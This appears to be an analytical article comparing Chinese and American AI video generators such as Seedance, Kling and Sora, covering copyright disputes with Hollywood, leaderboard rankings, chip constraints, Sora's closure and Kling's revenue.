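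ByteDance was more specific about its safeguards in the CapCut release in late March. In CapCut's announcement, *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0*, it promised to block videos made from pictures or footage of real faces and the unauthorised generation of intellectual property. It had also hired an outside firm for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to break the safeguards. The Next Web (2026) adds that every clip would carry a visible watermark, content credentials (a standard record of a file's origin) and an invisible watermark meant to survive editing, and that ByteDance would also monitor material after people had shared it. These measures put checks at all three points. The Next Web called the safeguards substantive "at least on paper", which was fair because nobody had yet tested them independently.

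ByteDance and the association ended their dispute with an agreement on 17 August 2026. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reports that it covers both Seedance and ByteDance's image model, Seedream. According to TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, the stronger protections are in Seedance 2.5, and the agreement extends to TikTok's American joint venture. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that the association now says ByteDance took its feedback and put new safeguards in place. This is more credible than ByteDance's own assurances, since the association had been its chief accuser. But the two sides gave few details, so outsiders can't tell how many infringing clips still get through.

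Better filters also don't address one of the association's original complaints, which was about how the model was trained. ByteDance had blamed users for the infringing clips, but the association replied in its February letter, quoted by ArcaMax, that "it is ByteDance itself that trained its model" on the studios' works without consent. Blocking Darth Vader in the finished clips doesn't undo that training if it was unlawful.

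Yang had raised the same issue about Kling in 2024. He noted that Kuaishou could train on the enormous store of video its users had uploaded, and asked the company what it had used. Kuaishou answered that it used "publicly available data from the global internet" and gave no specifics. OpenAI had been no more specific about Sora. Publicly available material, such as a film trailer on YouTube, can still be under copyright.

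ByteDance faces a related lawsuit in the United States over YouTube videos that it allegedly copied to train MagicVideo, another of its video models. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reported in October that the suit could go ahead.

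## What the releases showed about the gap between US and Chinese labs

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, likened the Sora demo to a "barrel of cold water poured down China's head". *OpenAI’s Sora pours ‘cold water’ on China’s AI dreams* (Feng and Jiang) quotes him as adding that it forced people to see how far ahead the leaders overseas were. US export restrictions were already keeping Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China. Within days of the demo, the Chinese government urged its state-owned companies to embrace AI and picked ten of them to promote it.

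The people trying to build a rival to Sora were calmer. Zhu Jun, the Tsinghua professor who is Shengshu's chief scientist, thought the gap was narrower than when ChatGPT came out. His team submitted its U-ViT paper two months before the diffusion transformer design that Sora builds on was published, according to ChinAI's *Can Chinese companies keep up with Sora?*, a newsletter with a translated interview from March 2024. Zhu said the team lacked resources, so it had put images first and worked on videos of only a few seconds. Shengshu's chief executive, Tang Jiayu, cited an industry estimate that a Sora-like project needed about 10,000 of Nvidia's A-series chips.

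ByteDance had about 200,000 high-end chips, according to a rough calculation in ChinAI. That is 20 times Tang's figure, so chips were a much bigger obstacle for a startup than for the largest platforms, though the platforms also had other uses for them. On 22 May 2024, 15 days before Kuaishou announced Kling, Caixin's *China’s Dwindling AI Chip Stockpile Leaves Little Room for Sora Copycats* reported that most Chinese firms saw little business case for a race in generative video.

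### The argument from user videos

In his June 2024 article, Yang noted that Kling was similar in design to OpenAI's Sora and was available to the public earlier. He thought it "may have a key advantage" in Kuaishou's store of user videos, but he did not write that China had overtaken the United States.

Kuaishou's answer about "publicly available data" neither confirms nor rules out this advantage, since the phrase could include public clips on Kuaishou. OpenAI was equally vague about Sora's training data, so outsiders couldn't compare the two.

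Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026) makes a fuller version of the argument. Kuaishou had 409 million daily users in the second quarter of 2025, who spent more than two hours a day on the app. Besides videos, a platform of that size collects edits and signs of what people like, which help developers tune a model. The article also gives the best objection, that Google has YouTube. A large store of user videos may help explain why Kuaishou and ByteDance do well, but it can't be a specifically Chinese advantage.

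### "Miles ahead"

Yang's March 2026 WIRED article cites a much stronger claim by Afra Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, who considered China "miles ahead" in AI video and behind in coding tools. Yang himself concluded that legal risk and a shortage of compute were holding Chinese video AI back. Both could be right, since a company can have the best model and still be unable to serve everyone who wants it.

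OpenAI showed its model first, but Kuaishou was the first of the two to let people use one, so release dates don't settle who was ahead. The demo is better evidence of technical ability, because OpenAI already had a working model when it chose not to release it. Later, ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 a little over four months after Sora 2. *Why is China's Video AI Industry So Good?* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) notes that analysts had expected Chinese models to take 18 to 24 months to catch up in quality, but the models took only months.

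### What blind votes measure

Most comparisons of quality now rely on blind votes. On the site behind Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, a visitor sees two clips made from the same prompt and picks one without knowing which models made them. The site turns the votes into Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected share of the votes between them is

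P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a 50-point lead, 10^(−0.125) is about 0.75, so P is 1/1.75, or about 57 per cent. Only the difference between two scores on the same list is meaningful, so a score of 1,211 on one site can't be compared with 1,457 on another.

*AI Video Benchmarks Explained* advises readers to treat models within 30 to 50 points of each other as tied. This is sensible for someone choosing a tool, who would hardly notice the difference, but a 50-point lead based on thousands of votes is usually too large to be due to chance.

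The site Arena runs similar votes, and its rankings changed quickly in the first half of 2026. On 27 January, just before Seedance 2.0 came out, Arena (2026) ranked American models in the top seven places and one from Alibaba eighth. The top seven were still American on 6 March, the day after Yang's article. By 12 May, Arena ranked ByteDance first and Alibaba second, ahead of Google and OpenAI.

| Date (2026) | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Expected result between the two |
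|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1,370 | 1,266 | US model wins 65% |
| 6 March | 1,381 | 1,347 | US model wins 55% |
| 12 May | 1,372 | 1,457 | Chinese model wins 62% |

ByteDance's best score on the March list was almost the same as in January, so Seedance 2.0 was probably missing from it. Wang was therefore right about the direction of the gap before the Arena list showed it. Artificial Analysis had a similar result that spring, with Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse tied at 1,211 and Google's Veo 3.1 at 1,094. But "miles ahead" was an exaggeration, because even a 117-point lead implies that voters would prefer Google's clip about one time in three.

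By November, Chinese models had lost their lead on Arena. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on both of Arena's video lists on 5 November, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. In the week of 9 to 15 November, Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 were sixth and seventh, and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 was eighth, according to the Chinese site IT之家's weekly rankings summary, *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Wan 3.0 had entered the top three in September, IT之家 reported that month.

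Other rankings from the same autumn favour Chinese models:

- **Artificial Analysis, text to video.** At the end of September, the best American model was Utopai X, made by a film company, with a score of 1,150. It was second worldwide, according to 机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型？* (2026), so a model from outside the United States was first.
- **Artificial Analysis, image to video.** In late November, Sand AI's new MAGI-2 was first in this category, in which the user supplies a starting picture, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026).
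- **SuperCLUE, image to video.** On this Chinese benchmark, MiniMax's H3 scored 71.46 in October, ahead of Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash with 67.38 and Seedance 2.5 with 64.63.

The SuperCLUE scores partly reflect content checks. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) explains that some prompts scored zero because a model refused to show real people, blocked the content or couldn't make a long enough clip. This lowered the scores of both Seedance 2.5 and Google's model, so MiniMax's lead may be partly due to looser filters. The test also predates Google's latest version.

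Neither country has a clear lead in quality as of late 2026. Rankings vary by task and site, and a new release can change them within weeks. The results also weaken the argument that access to user videos gives a company an advantage. MiniMax and Sand AI don't own a large video platform, but they ranked first on lists where Kuaishou and ByteDance, which do, might have been expected to win.

### Training on weaker chips

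In spring 2024, the doubt was whether Chinese companies had enough chips to train a model like Sora. Seedance 2.0 suggests that the best-supplied of them did. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises a Chinese report that ByteDance trained the model on large numbers of H20s. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export rules, and it has a fraction of the training performance of the B200, from the Blackwell generation that American labs were installing. The report relies on anonymous sources, but if it is right, ByteDance reached the top of the spring rankings with much weaker hardware.

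A developer trains each version of a model once, but every clip a customer orders takes more compute. The hours-long queue that Yang described in March came from a shortage of compute for generating clips, which limited how many people could use Seedance 2.0 but didn't make its clips any worse. ByteDance may also have saved compute on each clip, since the version that led Artificial Analysis's rankings made 720p video, while Kling's best entries made 1080p.

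American labs were also short of compute. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), all the leading AI companies lacked enough processing power for both research and products. But Chinese companies, unlike American ones, can't legally buy the best chips even when they have the money.

Chinese labs also have very different amounts of money, and treating them as one competitor hides a difference that matters a great deal to Kuaishou. ByteDance plans capital spending of about 200 billion yuan a year, according to DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*. That is nearly eight times the 26 billion yuan that Kuaishou expects to spend in 2026, which is more than double the roughly 11 billion it spent in 2025. 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026) reports that most of Kuaishou's spending goes on compute for Kling and other large models, and that the company now intends to rent more of Kling's computing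 power.

### Sora's closure and Kling's revenue

On 24 March 2026, 19 days after Yang's article, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cited growing demand for compute and said the research team would continue to work on simulating the world to advance robotics. Axios reported that OpenAI was putting capital, chips and business products ahead of experiments as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. OpenAI thus gave up Sora, whose demo had alarmed China, partly because of the same compute constraint that Yang had just described at ByteDance.

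Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) puts Sora's cost at about $1 million a day, while thehuman2ai's *OpenAI shuts down Sora* (2026) puts it at about $15 million. The second source also estimates that a ten-second clip cost about $1.30 and that usage peaked at around a million active users. At that price, $15 million would pay for 11.5 million clips a day, or more than 11 per active user, which is hard to believe as a daily average. The lower estimate is more plausible because it implies less than one clip per user. Even at $1 million a day, Sora would have used up its lifetime revenue of about $2.1 million in just over two days.

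OpenAI also charged outside developers less than the estimated cost of making a clip. Artificial Analysis lists Sora 2 at $6 a minute, or $1 for ten seconds. Kling 3.0 at 1080p cost $20.16 a minute and scored only slightly higher, so some customers were evidently willing to pay far more than OpenAI charged.

Tech Buzz China sees Sora's closure as a purely commercial failure. It considers Sora's output better than that of its Chinese competitors, but says the product earned almost nothing, could make only 12 seconds of video at a time and faced expensive litigation. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) also reports a lack of revenue, but it cites industry sources who told The Verge that Sora's quality lagged behind that of competing models.

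The rankings partly support each of them. On Arena's list of 6 March, OpenAI's best model was only 20 points ahead of the best Chinese one, and in May it was 89 points behind ByteDance's. Seedance 2.0 had been out in China for more than a month when OpenAI announced the closure, so Tech Buzz China's claim about quality is probably true of the older Chinese models but not of the newest. The commercial explanation doesn't depend on that claim. The closure is also weak evidence about American video AI in general, since Google led Arena's lists eight months later.

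Kling brought in more than 1 billion yuan ($147 million) in 2025, and Kuaishou expected to double that in 2026, according to Caixin's *China’s Tech Titans Tussle in AI Video Gold Rush* (2026). DoNews puts Kling's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 alone at more than 850 million yuan, over three times the figure a year earlier. Analysts expected about the same in the third quarter. If they were right, Kling earned about 1.7 billion yuan in those two quarters, and Kuaishou could easily meet its target for the year.

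Kling's revenue doesn't show that it is profitable, however. At 850 million yuan a quarter, Kling would bring in 3.4 billion a year, about 13 per cent of Kuaishou's capital spending for 2026. The comparison is rough, because the equipment will last several years and also serves other models. Kuaishou as a whole lost 960 million yuan in the third quarter, after a profit of 4.5 billion a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026). Advertising and live-streaming income fell, while research spending rose by 42 per cent. DoNews attributes almost all of that rise to model training and compute.

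Investors are still optimistic. At the end of October Kling completed a $3 billion funding round that valued it at about $18 billion, more than the stock market value of Kuaishou, which still owns about 68 per cent of Kling. The flat third quarter and falling prices are reasons for caution. Google cut its price by 30 per cent in November, and Sand AI charges half a yuan per second for MAGI-2, which 量子位 describes as a tenth of the price of comparable closed models. Kling has outlived Sora, but its parent company has paid for much of its compute.

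### Video, chatbots and coding tools

Success in video is weak evidence of strength in language models. According to Pekingnology, ByteDance could compete with the best in video but not in language models, where Moonshot, a much smaller Chinese company, overtook it with Kimi K3. Some ByteDance researchers wanted to catch up by training on the output of stronger models, but founder Zhang Yiming refused and said the company could accept being behind for a while.

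The difference between the fields may partly reflect where American companies put their effort. Asia Society argues that the United States concentrated money and prestige on language and coding, and OpenAI's decision to close Sora fits that account. But a company with enough resources doesn't have to choose between text and video. Google had the top two models on Arena's general text list in the same month that it led in video.

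The best Chinese model on that text list was Kimi K3, which ranked 22nd in the last full week of November, according to IT之家. The gap was smaller than that rank suggests. Kimi K3 was 39 points behind the leader, so voters should prefer its answer to the leader's about 44 per cent of the time.

Wang's remark about coding tools was nearly out of date by early August. IT之家 reported then that Kimi K3 ranked second and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max fourth on Arena's list for front-end coding, which means building the part of a website or app that users see. Kimi K3 was only 29 points behind Anthropic's leading model. By late November, the best Chinese entry, Qwen4 Max, was ninth and 70 points behind, and the next was 17th.

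The gap is wider on Arena's list for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps and are closer to what programmers now use. Qwen4 Max was the best Chinese model there in late November, in 18th place. It scored 7.3 per cent on the site's measure of net improvement, against 27.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Nine months after Yang quoted Wang, Wang's remark about coding has held up better than the one about video.
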